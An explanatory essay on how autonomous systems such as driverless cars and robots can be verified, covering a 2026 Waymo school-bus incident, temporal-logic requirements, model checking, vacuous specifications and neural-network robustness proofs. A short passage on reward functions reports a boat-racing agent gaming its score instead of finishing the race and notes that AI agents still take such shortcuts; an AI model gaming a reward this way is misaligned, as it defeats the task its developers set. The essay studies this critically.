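# What can be guaranteed about autonomous systems, from goals and perception to situation and law

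## What has to be assured, and why accuracy does not show it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and works out for itself how to reach it, with little human intervention and in surroundings that its designers could not fully foresee. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines, underwater vehicles that follow pipelines, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Before such systems operate near people, their builders and regulators need reasons to believe that they will behave acceptably. Developers often report how accurately a system recognises objects, but that figure concerns only one part of the system. An incident with a driverless car in Texas illustrates how many other parts have to work.

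At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. An empty Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was coming the other way on the undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars on the bus's side of the road then passed it. The Jaguar's software sent a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The assistant replied "No", and the Jaguar drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Jaguar also drove past, and there was no crash.

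This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, released on 3 March. The board had not yet determined a probable cause. The notice does not explain why the assistant answered "No", how the car's software had interpreted the lights, or whether the software checked the answer against its sensors.

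Several things had to go right for the car to stay where it was. It needed a goal that put the safety of children above continuing the trip. Its perception software had to turn sensor data into "school bus", "red lights flashing" and "stop arm out". It then had to infer that pupils were boarding and that traffic had to wait, and choose an action that suited the situation. Someone had to have written the Texas rule into the software in a form that covered an undivided road with two lanes each way. Once the software requested help from a human, either the human had to be right or the software had to detect that the human was wrong.

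Companies and critics disagree about how much depends on that last link. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants as people who answer specific requests from the car with advice that the system can use or reject. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that the senator questioned assured him that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin incident casts doubt on that assurance. Waymo's description may be accurate and still offer little comfort, because the power to reject bad advice is only as useful as the system's independent ability to recognise it, and a system that requests help probably could not settle the matter from its own information.

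### Rules about beliefs and rules about the world

Researchers call the stored conclusions on which such software acts its "beliefs", without implying that the machine has a mind. Suppose engineers had proved that, at every moment, if the system believes the signals are active, the car stays stopped. Write A for "the signals are active", B(A) for "the system believes A", and S for "the car stays stopped". The proof then establishes B(A) → S. But the law requires A → S, because the statute concerns lights and stop arms, not the contents of a computer's memory. Deriving the second statement from the first requires a third, A → B(A), meaning that whenever the signals are active, the system believes they are.

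In Austin, A was true and S was false, so at least one of A → B(A) and B(A) → S failed. The exchange with the assistant suggests that the problem was the belief, A → B(A), though the preliminary account does not establish this. If so, the failure on East Oltorf Street could have happened even if the decision rule, B(A) → S, had been proved correct.

Real proofs about autonomous systems take this form. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a robot that lifts rubble to free a trapped person. The researchers could not prove that the robot would eventually believe the person was free, because nobody can be sure what its sensors will report. They could prove that if the robot believes a person is at a certain position, it will eventually intend to free that person. The paper states that the method assesses the choices the agent makes given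 its beliefs, not what happens around it.

Such a proof is still useful because it removes one possible cause of failure and helps to tell failures apart afterwards. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) distinguish a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit from one that speeds because it has concluded that this is the only way to avoid an accident. The two cars need different repairs, and a regulator might judge them differently. But good reasoning does not make up for bad information. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives an example of a system that makes the worst available decision because it trusts its sensors and chooses rationally.

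### What a guarantee consists of

There is no agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering association IEEE, settles on three characteristics: independent decision-making to accomplish goals, limited human intervention, and operation in complex and unpredictable environments. Intelligence is not among them. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone and even cleverly, but the group calls it automated because its owners control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it will do. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) bases the distinction on how the system decides. An automatic system carries out decisions its designers made in advance, whereas an autonomous one assesses its possible actions by simulating them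 on the basis of its beliefs. The difference matters for assurance because an engineer can, at least in principle, read through an automatic system's decisions before it is switched on.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of its requirements. Validation checks whether the specification matches what people actually want. A car could pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the specification required the car to stop for a school bus but did not specify for how long, a car that stopped for two seconds and drove on would meet it.

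Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases and examining the results. It can uncover unexpected faults, but it covers only the cases that were run. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about certifying a system from records of its past operation: the certificate would cover only the recorded runs, not others that could still occur. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all the behaviours of a model. An assurance case brings such results together. Fisher and colleagues define it as a structured argument by the developers that, with respect to named concerns such as safety or security, the system is fit for its intended use.

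Every formal guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, this model satisfies this specification." The assumptions, the model and the specification can each fail to match the real world.

The model is a simplification of the system. As Leahy and colleagues explain, many complex systems are too difficult to prove things about directly, so engineers build an abstraction that keeps the features relevant to the requirements and write proofs about the abstraction. A model of a car might include a fixed braking force, while the real car has worn brake pads and is on a wet road. Engineers call this difference the reality gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm that has to grasp orbiting debris. Its developers formalised 20 requirements and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that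 had appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware.

The assumptions concern whatever lies outside the model, including the weather, other road users, the sensors and the remote assistants who answer the car's questions. When one of them is false, the theorem remains true as mathematics but no longer applies to the car. A proof that the Jaguar would obey the school-bus law might have rested on the assumption that remote assistants answer correctly, which did not hold on 12 January. Fisher and colleagues find that certification now often rests on the assumptions that the set of possible hazards is finite, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's lifetime. These assumptions are reasonable for a lift but much less so for a household robot that goes on learning. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude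 in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of US workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so whoever makes one should state explicitly what it does not guarantee.

The specification can be wrong or incomplete even when the model and the assumptions are sound. Some requirements are also hard to state precisely. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians is already hard to define, and Farrell and colleagues also list the requirement to be polite and let people pass when this is culturally appropriate. Verification needs something definite to prove, and Topcu and colleagues call the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for it.

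### Why accuracy falls short

Accuracy is the share of examples in a test set that a classifier labels correctly. It is relevant evidence about safety, because a network that misses most stop arms will make A → B(A) false most of the time, and no amount of care elsewhere in the car's design will make up for that. But accuracy does not measure how safe the whole system is.

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Farrell and colleagues give the example of software that misreads a give-way sign. If it takes the sign for a stop sign, the car stops unnecessarily and causes a short delay. If it takes the sign for a 30 mph speed limit, the car may enter the junction without yielding. Each mistake counts as one error, so two detectors with the same accuracy can lead to very different numbers of crashes.

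The accuracy figure also applies on the road only if the road resembles the test set. Developers usually compute it from data they collected to build and test the system, and nothing ensures that these data are representative. People carrying umbrellas may be rare in the data, and kinds of road furniture introduced later will be missing. Once the system is in use, even measuring the loss of accuracy may be difficult, because often nobody has recorded the right answers to compare with the system's output.

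Accuracy also leaves out the effects of acting on a label. In a test set, a wrong label on one image has no effect on the next image. On the road, a car that moves off because of a wrong label is closer to the bus a second later and has less time to correct itself. Errors can also occur after recognition has finished. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that detects a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. The label "person" is defensible, but the inference from it is wrong, and counting correct labels would not detect that error.

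Finally, accuracy does not show whether the system pursues the right goal or obeys the law. In earlier school-bus violations, Waymo cars yielded to the bus and then moved off to avoid impeding it or another priority vehicle, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A better bus detector would not have fixed this, because the fault was in how the software predicted other vehicles' intentions and what it then prioritized. In November 2026 the regulator was still examining whether the software remedy was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

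### Uncertainty and context

Leahy and colleagues trace the difficulty of verifying autonomous systems to two sources, uncertainty and context. They worry most about uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. Engineers can put a probability on a known type of sensor fault, but they cannot model a feature of the environment that nobody has thought of. Such gaps appear when people deploy a system outside the setting it was designed for, when its surroundings change over time, and when its own actions change them.

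The group uses "context" to mean the legal, ethical and social circumstances of a decision. The maker of an ordinary car does not have to verify that the car stops for school buses, because that duty falls on the driver. When software replaces the driver, the duty becomes a requirement on the software's decisions, and engineers have to express it in a form they can check. Context also includes matters much less definite than a traffic rule. In the group's example, a healthcare system has correctly detected that a patient needs some intervention. Judging how to explain this to the patient and whether to involve anyone else is a different problem.

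Both difficulties arise in the picture of the world that the system maintains. Leahy and colleagues write that it is unclear how to verify that this picture is correct, and that its effects on behaviour are not well understood. Combining verified parts is a further problem. For example, a car may be required to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Perceiving the pedestrian involves sensor signals, deciding to stop involves rules and plans, and carrying out the decision involves braking. Verification may be feasible within any one of these, but a claim about the whole car has to connect all three, and each uses different mathematics.

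Purely software agents have the same problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) sets out what safe delegation to such an agent requires. The agent must interpret the request correctly, and the person making it must have the authority to do so. Each action must be permissible under current conditions, and the environment must carry it out as expected. Somebody or something must then observe the final state and any important side effects, and failures must lead to containment or recovery. The agent's explanation of what it did, however fluent, is not evidence that any of these requirements was met.

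*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, dated 25 June 2026, is the most recent broad statement from researchers in this field. It grew out of a five-day workshop in June 2024, where 30 participants worked from 11 case studies ranging from nuclear inspection to hospital triage. Its diagnosis is close to the IEEE group's, but it is not independent confirmation, because Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Brian Logan contributed to both. The report adds a good deal on combining evidence. One promising approach gives each component its own assumptions and guarantees, so that engineers can prove one component correct and test another, then check that each component's guarantees cover what its neighbours assume. Farrell and colleagues regard the rest of the problem as open. They ask whether different techniques provide different levels of confidence, whether anyone could calculate an overall figure,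 and how to be sure that two techniques applied to the same system have verified the same property.

The clearest successes the workshop identified are robots in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can keep the assumptions true by controlling the building. Some of these robots would count as automated rather than autonomous under the IEEE group's definition, so the strongest evidence comes from borderline cases of autonomy. For open surroundings, the workshop's roadmap puts languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees 10 to 20 years away, and broad regulatory acceptance more than 20 years away. In February 2026, Waymo was already providing over 400,000 rides a week in such surroundings.

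## Turning goals into requirements that can be checked

A passenger in a self-driving car might state the goal as "get me there and don't hurt anyone". A verification tool cannot use that sentence, because the tool requires conditions that are definitely true or false at every moment. Engineers might define arrival as "the car has stopped within 50 metres of the address and the passenger has stepped out". Harm is harder to define. A bruise, a missed flight and a death are all harms, and a car's sensors cannot detect most of them. Engineers could check for collisions instead, since sensors can usually register those, but that requirement would not cover a passenger who faints in an overheated cabin.

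The goal now consists of a few plain conditions: the passenger is aboard, the delivery is complete, the car is in a collision. It must also specify when each condition has to be true or false, because the car must avoid collisions throughout the trip but complete the delivery only once.

### Always and eventually

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. Its most common version for this purpose, linear temporal logic, treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of moments, at each of which every condition is either true or false. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, use three operators. G a ("globally") means that a is true from now on. F a ("finally", or eventually) means that a is true now or at some later moment. And a U b ("until") means that a stays true at least until b becomes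 true. With these operators, the goal becomes two formulas:

G ¬collision

G (aboard → F delivered)

The top formula means "at every moment, the car is not in a collision". The other means "at every moment, if a passenger is aboard, then the delivery is complete at that moment or later".

G ¬collision is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. If the car crashes, a recording up to that moment proves the violation, whatever the car does afterwards. G (aboard → F delivered) is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute it, because a passenger still in the car when the recording ends might arrive later. To make such a requirement testable, engineers usually add a deadline. Adding "within 60 minutes" turns it into a safety property, because a recording can show that the passenger did not arrive in time.

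The choice of operator can change a requirement completely. For the Texas school-bus rule, G (signals → F stopped) would allow a car to drive past the bus and stop an hour later, while G (signals → stopped) requires the car to be stationary whenever the signals are active.

Temporal logic is the usual language for stating requirements in this field. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers and found that 90 used it to state their properties. Another 21 used a probabilistic version, which can express, for example, that a property must hold with probability at least 0.99.

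### Restricted English and the debris-removal robot

Few engineers write such formulas comfortably. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is free software that lets them write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH and translates them into temporal logic. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe four projects in which they used it. A FRETISH sentence has up to five fields: scope, condition, component, timing and response. One requirement for a hospital ventilator reads "in StartUpMode mode when initDone Controller shall at the next timepoint satisfy SelfTestMode". Here the scope is start-up mode, the condition is that initialisation has finished, and the controller must enter self-test mode at the next step. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. Timing is easy to get wrong, so FRET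 also explains each requirement in words and a diagram and provides a simulator (*Monitoring ROS2*, 2022).

The debris-removal project shows how a goal becomes a list of detailed requirements. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) began with an almost finished system, a spacecraft whose robotic arm has to catch a spent rocket motor. They wrote two top-level requirements: the spacecraft shall grasp the target at the best grasping point and draw it closer, and it shall not collide with the target. Like the passenger's goal, these include one thing to achieve and one to avoid. From them, the team derived 18 more detailed requirements for particular parts of the system. For example, the camera has to be at least half a metre from the target, the target has to be motionless before contact, and the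 software has to report an error if it finds no suitable grasp.

The requirements were specific enough for the team to choose a method for each. They used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that a model of the code met the requirements on image processing and grasp selection. For eight requirements they generated monitors, which checked logs from a simulation and from a physical test rig. They neither proved nor monitored three requirements. They met one of these, on camera distance, by placing the camera half a metre away themselves.

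The real arm could not meet two of the requirements. One required a pulling distance of 0.3 to 0.5 metres, but the arm's safety mode limited it to a shorter pull. The other required a gripping force of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. The team relaxed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and 100 to 180 newtons. Changing a requirement to fit the machine is reasonable if the new version still serves the goal. There was some evidence that the force requirement still had a purpose, because when the team deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons, the target slipped out of the gripper and the monitors reported the violation.

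Seventeen of the 20 requirements specify no timing, and in that case FRET's formula uses "eventually", as Farrell and colleagues mention in their account of the four projects. One of these requirements is "The point cloud shall not be empty", where the point cloud is the set of 3D points that the camera produces. Under the default reading, a single non-empty point cloud during the whole mission would be enough. The monitor that the team built for this requirement checks that the cloud is never empty, which is surely what they meant. The formula and the monitor therefore differ in meaning, and only someone who compares them with the English sentence would notice.

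### Model checking an agent's decisions

Once requirements exist, someone has to show that the system meets them. This is easiest when the part that makes decisions is symbolic, meaning it consists of explicit statements and rules. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, contrasts symbolic programs with neural networks, whose decisions are much harder to inspect, and recommends symbolic methods for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems.

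A common symbolic design is the belief-desire-intention agent, whose desires are its long-term goals and whose intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Engineers can verify such an agent by model checking, an automatic search through every state the program can reach. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues illustrate this in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* with a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person buried in rubble.

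1. The engineers write the agent's program as a set of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of actions. One plan applies when the robot sees nobody in its current square and knows of an unchecked one. The robot then marks the current square as empty and moves on.
2. They list every input the program can receive from outside. Here the sensors report either that a person is visible or that nobody is.
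3. They write the property in temporal logic with an added operator B for "the agent believes". One example is G (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)). Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
4. The model checker runs the program. Each time the program requests sensor data, the checker tries one possible answer, follows the consequences, then returns to that point and tries the other.
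5. If any path breaks the property, the checker has found a fault. If it exhausts all the paths without finding one, the property holds whatever the sensors report.

The checker in this work, AJPF, runs the agent's actual decision-making code rather than a separate model that might not match it.

A conventional safety requirement would be G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". The researchers replace it with G B(¬bad), "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". They then prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They give up the stronger claim because any proof about the real world would depend on a model of the rubble, the motors and the weather, and even the modellers might overlook some of its assumptions. The agent has a finite number of choices, but their effects are typically infinite.

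The paper paraphrases its formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is weaker than the formula itself. An agent with a failed sensor and no beliefs about danger would satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula.

Engineers can turn a proof about what a robot believes into a proof about what is true by stating their assumptions. On a three-by-three grid, the model checker established that a robot that never sees the person will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. The researchers then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they share a square, it is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. With these, a theorem prover derived that the robot will find the person. The proof fails if the person can move, because the two could keep missing each other. A rescue team can read the assumptions and judge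 whether they hold at the site, which is an advantage over a single proof about "the robot in its environment".

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically at short distances. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verified the agent that decides when a vehicle may join or leave. One property was that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes it has received the leader's agreement. Verifying this one agent took around 12 hours, even though it had fairly few inputs. The time is due to the number of possible input combinations. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 1,024 combinations at a single step, and twenty allow more than a million.

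AJPF could not handle the whole platoon or timing in seconds. The team therefore built a simplified model of a leader and three followers and checked it with Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems, which verified the properties in under three seconds. One result was that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, given engineers' estimates of how long each manoeuvre lasts. To combine the two analyses, the researchers proved a theorem. They had checked the agent in a model of its surroundings that allowed every real behaviour and more, for example by replacing "the message arrives within three seconds" with "the message arrives eventually". Any decision that is correct under all those behaviours is therefore also correct in the real surroundings.

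When the team tried to add two procedures for coping with communication delays, AJPF could no longer verify any property. Delayed messages are a routine hazard on a motorway, so the verified agent lacked something that a deployed one would need. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later extended the work to cover the road space each vehicle needs, but still describes the agent checking as resource-heavy.

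### Checking the requirements themselves

A proof is worth little if the requirements are faulty, and some faults can be found before anyone builds a controller. The weakest check is for consistency, which means that at least one possible course of events satisfies all the requirements. For example, suppose we have G (signals → stopped) and add G (ambulance_behind → ¬stopped) so that the car never blocks an ambulance. The two are consistent because both can hold on any day when no ambulance comes up behind the car at a school bus.

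Realisability is more demanding than consistency. A specification is realisable if some controller could satisfy it whatever the environment does. Engineers can picture this as a game in which the environment chooses the buses and ambulances and the controller chooses the car's movements. The controller needs a strategy that always wins. Here the environment wins by sending an ambulance while the bus is loading, so the requirements are consistent but unrealisable, and someone has to decide which takes priority. The software that Waymo recalled over school buses mishandled a similar conflict.

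Even G (signals → stopped) is unrealisable by itself. If the signals come on when a car travelling at 30 mph is five metres away, no controller can stop it at that instant. The requirement needs either an allowance for braking or an assumption that the bus driver gives advance warning.

Software can perform this check for many specifications. FRET, for example, translates requirements into a form that other programs analyse for realisability, as Newcomb and Ochoa explain. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* takes the system's limited knowledge into account. It proves that an algorithm can always determine, for a given application domain, set of goals and range of possible beliefs, whether any system that decides based on such beliefs could succeed. If a specification is realisable, engineers can sometimes have software construct the controller from it. Wongpiromsarn,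 Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) survey this technique, called synthesis, in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*.

A controller built this way meets the requirements exactly as written, but it may meet them vacuously. A requirement holds vacuously when it holds for a trivial reason, usually because its "if" part never comes true. For example, a driverless taxi that stays locked in an empty garage forever meets the requirement "if a pedestrian is in the way, stop" because no pedestrian is ever in its way.

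| Requirement | Why the parked taxi meets it |
|---|---|
| G ¬collision | Nothing in the garage can hit it |
| G (signals → stopped) | It never meets a school bus, and it is always stationary |
| G (aboard → F delivered) | Nobody is ever aboard |

The parked taxi never violates the requirement, but it is useless. A vacuity check would expose this by testing whether "aboard" is true on any run. The engineers could then add G (request → F aboard), "every request eventually leads to a passenger on board". Customers make requests whether or not the taxi moves, so the parked taxi now fails. However, the new requirement is unrealisable, since a customer may never turn up. The natural repair is to make it conditional on the assumption that customers always board a taxi that is waiting for them. But a taxi that waits for one second and drives away makes this assumption false, so the whole requirement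 holds trivially. The engineers also need to specify how long the taxi must wait.

Real specifications contain similar faults. One requirement in the debris project was that the arm captures the target only at the best grasping point. Farrell and colleagues point out that this is trivially true for as long as the gripper grasps nothing. Another requirement is that the software "shall generate several candidate grasping points". Its formal version is length(grasps) ≥ 0, which is true of any list, so even a program that found no grasps would satisfy it. The Dafny step that selects the best grasp also requires a non-empty list, but a list with only one candidate would meet that condition.

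### Goals and rewards

Many autonomous systems learn their behaviour instead of following written rules. In reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function, which gives the system a number after each step, and training adjusts the system to maximise the total. Whereas a formula separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, a reward function scores everything on one scale, so enough of one thing can make up for a lack of another.

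Suppose a taxi earns 10 points per delivery and loses 1,000 for a collision. If driving aggressively allows one more delivery a day and raises the daily chance of a collision by half a percentage point, the taxi gains 10 points and loses 5 on average, so training favours it. If instead every trip carries a 2 per cent risk of collision, the taxi loses 10 points per delivery on average, and the best policy is to stay in the garage. Both policies follow from the point values and the collision risks, even though nobody wrote "drive aggressively" or "never move" into the reward function.

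In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described training a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but the system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. General AI agents still find comparable shortcuts in software tasks.

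The formula F finished would have exposed the fault immediately. Explicit requirements can have loopholes too, as the parked taxi shows. But people can read them and tools can search them for loopholes before the system runs, whereas developers often discover a loophole in a reward function only after the trained system has exploited it.

### Translation by language models

Writing formal requirements takes scarce expertise, so researchers have tried using large language models to translate requirements from ordinary language into formulas. The results published in 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-4o produced a formula with the right meaning in only 8.3 per cent of cases, and in about 15 per cent when the prompt included five worked examples. Most of the formulas were grammatical. The main fault was that the model used names for conditions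 that did not match the ones supplied, or invented new ones.

Newcomb and Ochoa reached a much more favourable conclusion with newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times, producing 450 formulas. They judged the models useful in practice as assistants, without special training. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the tests also differed. Newcomb and Ochoa assessed meaning by hand and accepted any logically sound version, while *NeuroNL2LTL* required the model to use a given vocabulary. Fifteen requirements are also too few to estimate how often rare but dangerous mistakes occur.

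Newcomb and Ochoa measure success by "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model gets one translation right in five, its pass@1 is 20 per cent, its pass@3 is 60 per cent and its pass@5 is 100 per cent. The last figure helps only a user who can recognise the correct formula among the five, which takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. They address this by having each model explain its formula in plain English, and they also suggest software that draws formulas as timelines. The drawing is safer because it comes from the formula itself, whereas a model that has misunderstood a requirement may still explain its formula fluently.

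*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that translation succeeds less often as the correct formula gets larger and its temporal operators more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence predicts difficulty less reliably, so even a short requirement can be hard to translate. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) attributes the difficulty of industrial requirements partly to timing that the text leaves implicit, the same weakness that affected the debris requirements. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, consider the accuracy of language models limited and use fixed templates instead. An engineer puts each requirement into controlled English, and software then generates the formal version. This takes more effort at the start, but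 it leaves a person responsible for the step where meaning is most easily lost.

### The gap between a specification and what people want

Even if the translation is perfect and the requirements are consistent, realisable and free of vacuity, critics can object that no proof could show the specification to be complete or faithful to what people intended. A proof relates formal statements to each other. To prove that a specification captures people's intentions, someone would first have to write those intentions down formally, and that document would itself need checking. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs do not remove this difficulty, because a proof can be correct even when the formula it proves is not what people intended.

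The objection is correct as a point of logic. Engineers can prove completeness only relative to a list, for example by showing that every hazard they have identified has a requirement to deal with it, but they cannot prove that the list itself is complete.

The usual reply is that validation can narrow the gap but not close it. One method is to describe concrete scenarios and compare what the formula permits with what people consider acceptable. If the taxi's passenger has a heart attack on the way to the office, the car can still satisfy G (aboard → F delivered) by continuing to the office and stopping outside. Almost anyone would want it to call for help or drive to a hospital. So "delivered" needs an exception, which checks for consistency or vacuity would not have revealed.

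Two cases support this reply. In their account of the FRET projects, Farrell and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace gave one research team 14 plain-English requirements for an aircraft engine controller. After the team talked with the company's experts and studied its test cases, it had 42. The additions spelled out details the original sentences had left open. On the debris robot, trials with real hardware showed that two requirements that had passed in simulation needed correcting.

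These cases show that validation finds faults, but they don't show how many remain. The method also depends on who takes part. A taxi company will probably consult passengers and its own engineers, but it has no contract with the children crossing in front of a school bus. Traffic law covers their interests to some extent, but engineers must first turn it into something a tool can check. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this step from written standards to formal specifications was not yet possible.

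## What can be proved about a perception network

Verifying a car's decisions does not prove that its beliefs are true. In the school-bus example, that would also require proving A → B(A), which means that whenever the signals are active, the car believes they are. Such beliefs usually come from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the network on labelled examples. Researchers cannot yet prove A → B(A) for a network that processes camera images, mainly because nobody can define A in terms of pixels. They can prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image do not change the network's output.

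### Local robustness as a formula

A network receives a colour image as a list x of numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a score for every possible label, and its answer f(x) is the label with the best score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at x if the following holds for every x′:

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ → f(x′) = f(x)

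Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single number. Screens and cameras usually use 256 shades, so δ = 1/255 lets every number move up or down by one shade. The property matters because a network that classifies ordinary images well may still classify an image differently after a change too small for a person to notice.

Testing cannot prove that a perception network handles every slightly altered version of an image correctly, because there are too many versions to check. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can go down one shade, stay the same or go up one shade, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits.

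### Exact search, bounds and branch-and-bound

Most verification methods exploit the simple structure of the neurons. A common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is "off" when z is negative and "on" when z is positive. If we fix the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard software can determine whether any permitted image changes the label.

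An exact search tries every pattern of on and off neurons, and n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof builds logical operations out of neurons. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. A network can therefore encode a large logic puzzle, and a verifier that was always fast would solve every such puzzle quickly.

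Bound propagation avoids the search by computing what range each neuron's output can have. Consider a toy bus detector with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The detector answers "bus" if the margin m = h₁ − h₂ − 15 is positive. Suppose both inputs are 10 in the original image. Then h₁ = 20, h₂ = 0 and m = 5, so the answer is "bus". Now let each input change by up to 2. Interval bounds carry the lowest and highest possible values forward one step at a time:

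| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 8 | 12 |
| h₁ | 8 + 8 = 16 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 8 − 12 = −4 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 4 |
| m | 16 − 4 − 15 = −3 | 24 − 0 − 15 = 9 |

The lower bound on m is negative, so the method cannot prove that the answer stays "bus". But the bound is too loose, because no permitted input makes m equal −3. h₁ is 16 only when x₁ is 8, and h₂ is 4 only when x₁ is 12. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent even though they share an input. In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

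Linear bounds are tighter because they express each neuron in terms of the inputs. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −4 and 4, h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. The other neuron is always on, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Substituting both gives m ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 17, which is at least −1. This improves on the bound of −3 but is still not enough for a proof.

Branch-and-bound combines bounds with search. It splits the problem on a neuron whose state is uncertain, here h₂, and computes new bounds for each case:

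- If h₂ is off, then m = x₁ + x₂ − 15, which is at least 1.
- If h₂ is on, then m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 15 = 2x₂ − 15, which is also at least 1.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the answer is "bus" for every permitted input. Branch-and-bound needed to examine only two patterns, rather than the four in an exact search, because the bounds had already shown that h₁ is always on. For a large network, the tool keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

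### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The first such proofs about networks from a realistic safety application concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and advises the drone to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers stored the advice in lookup tables that need several gigabytes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explains that this is a lot for a drone's onboard computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks, with 300 ReLUs each, to imitate the tables in under 3 megabytes.

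*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that neural networks did as well as the original table in simulation. But Katz and colleagues note that even the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work could not rule out a fault at some point between those tested.

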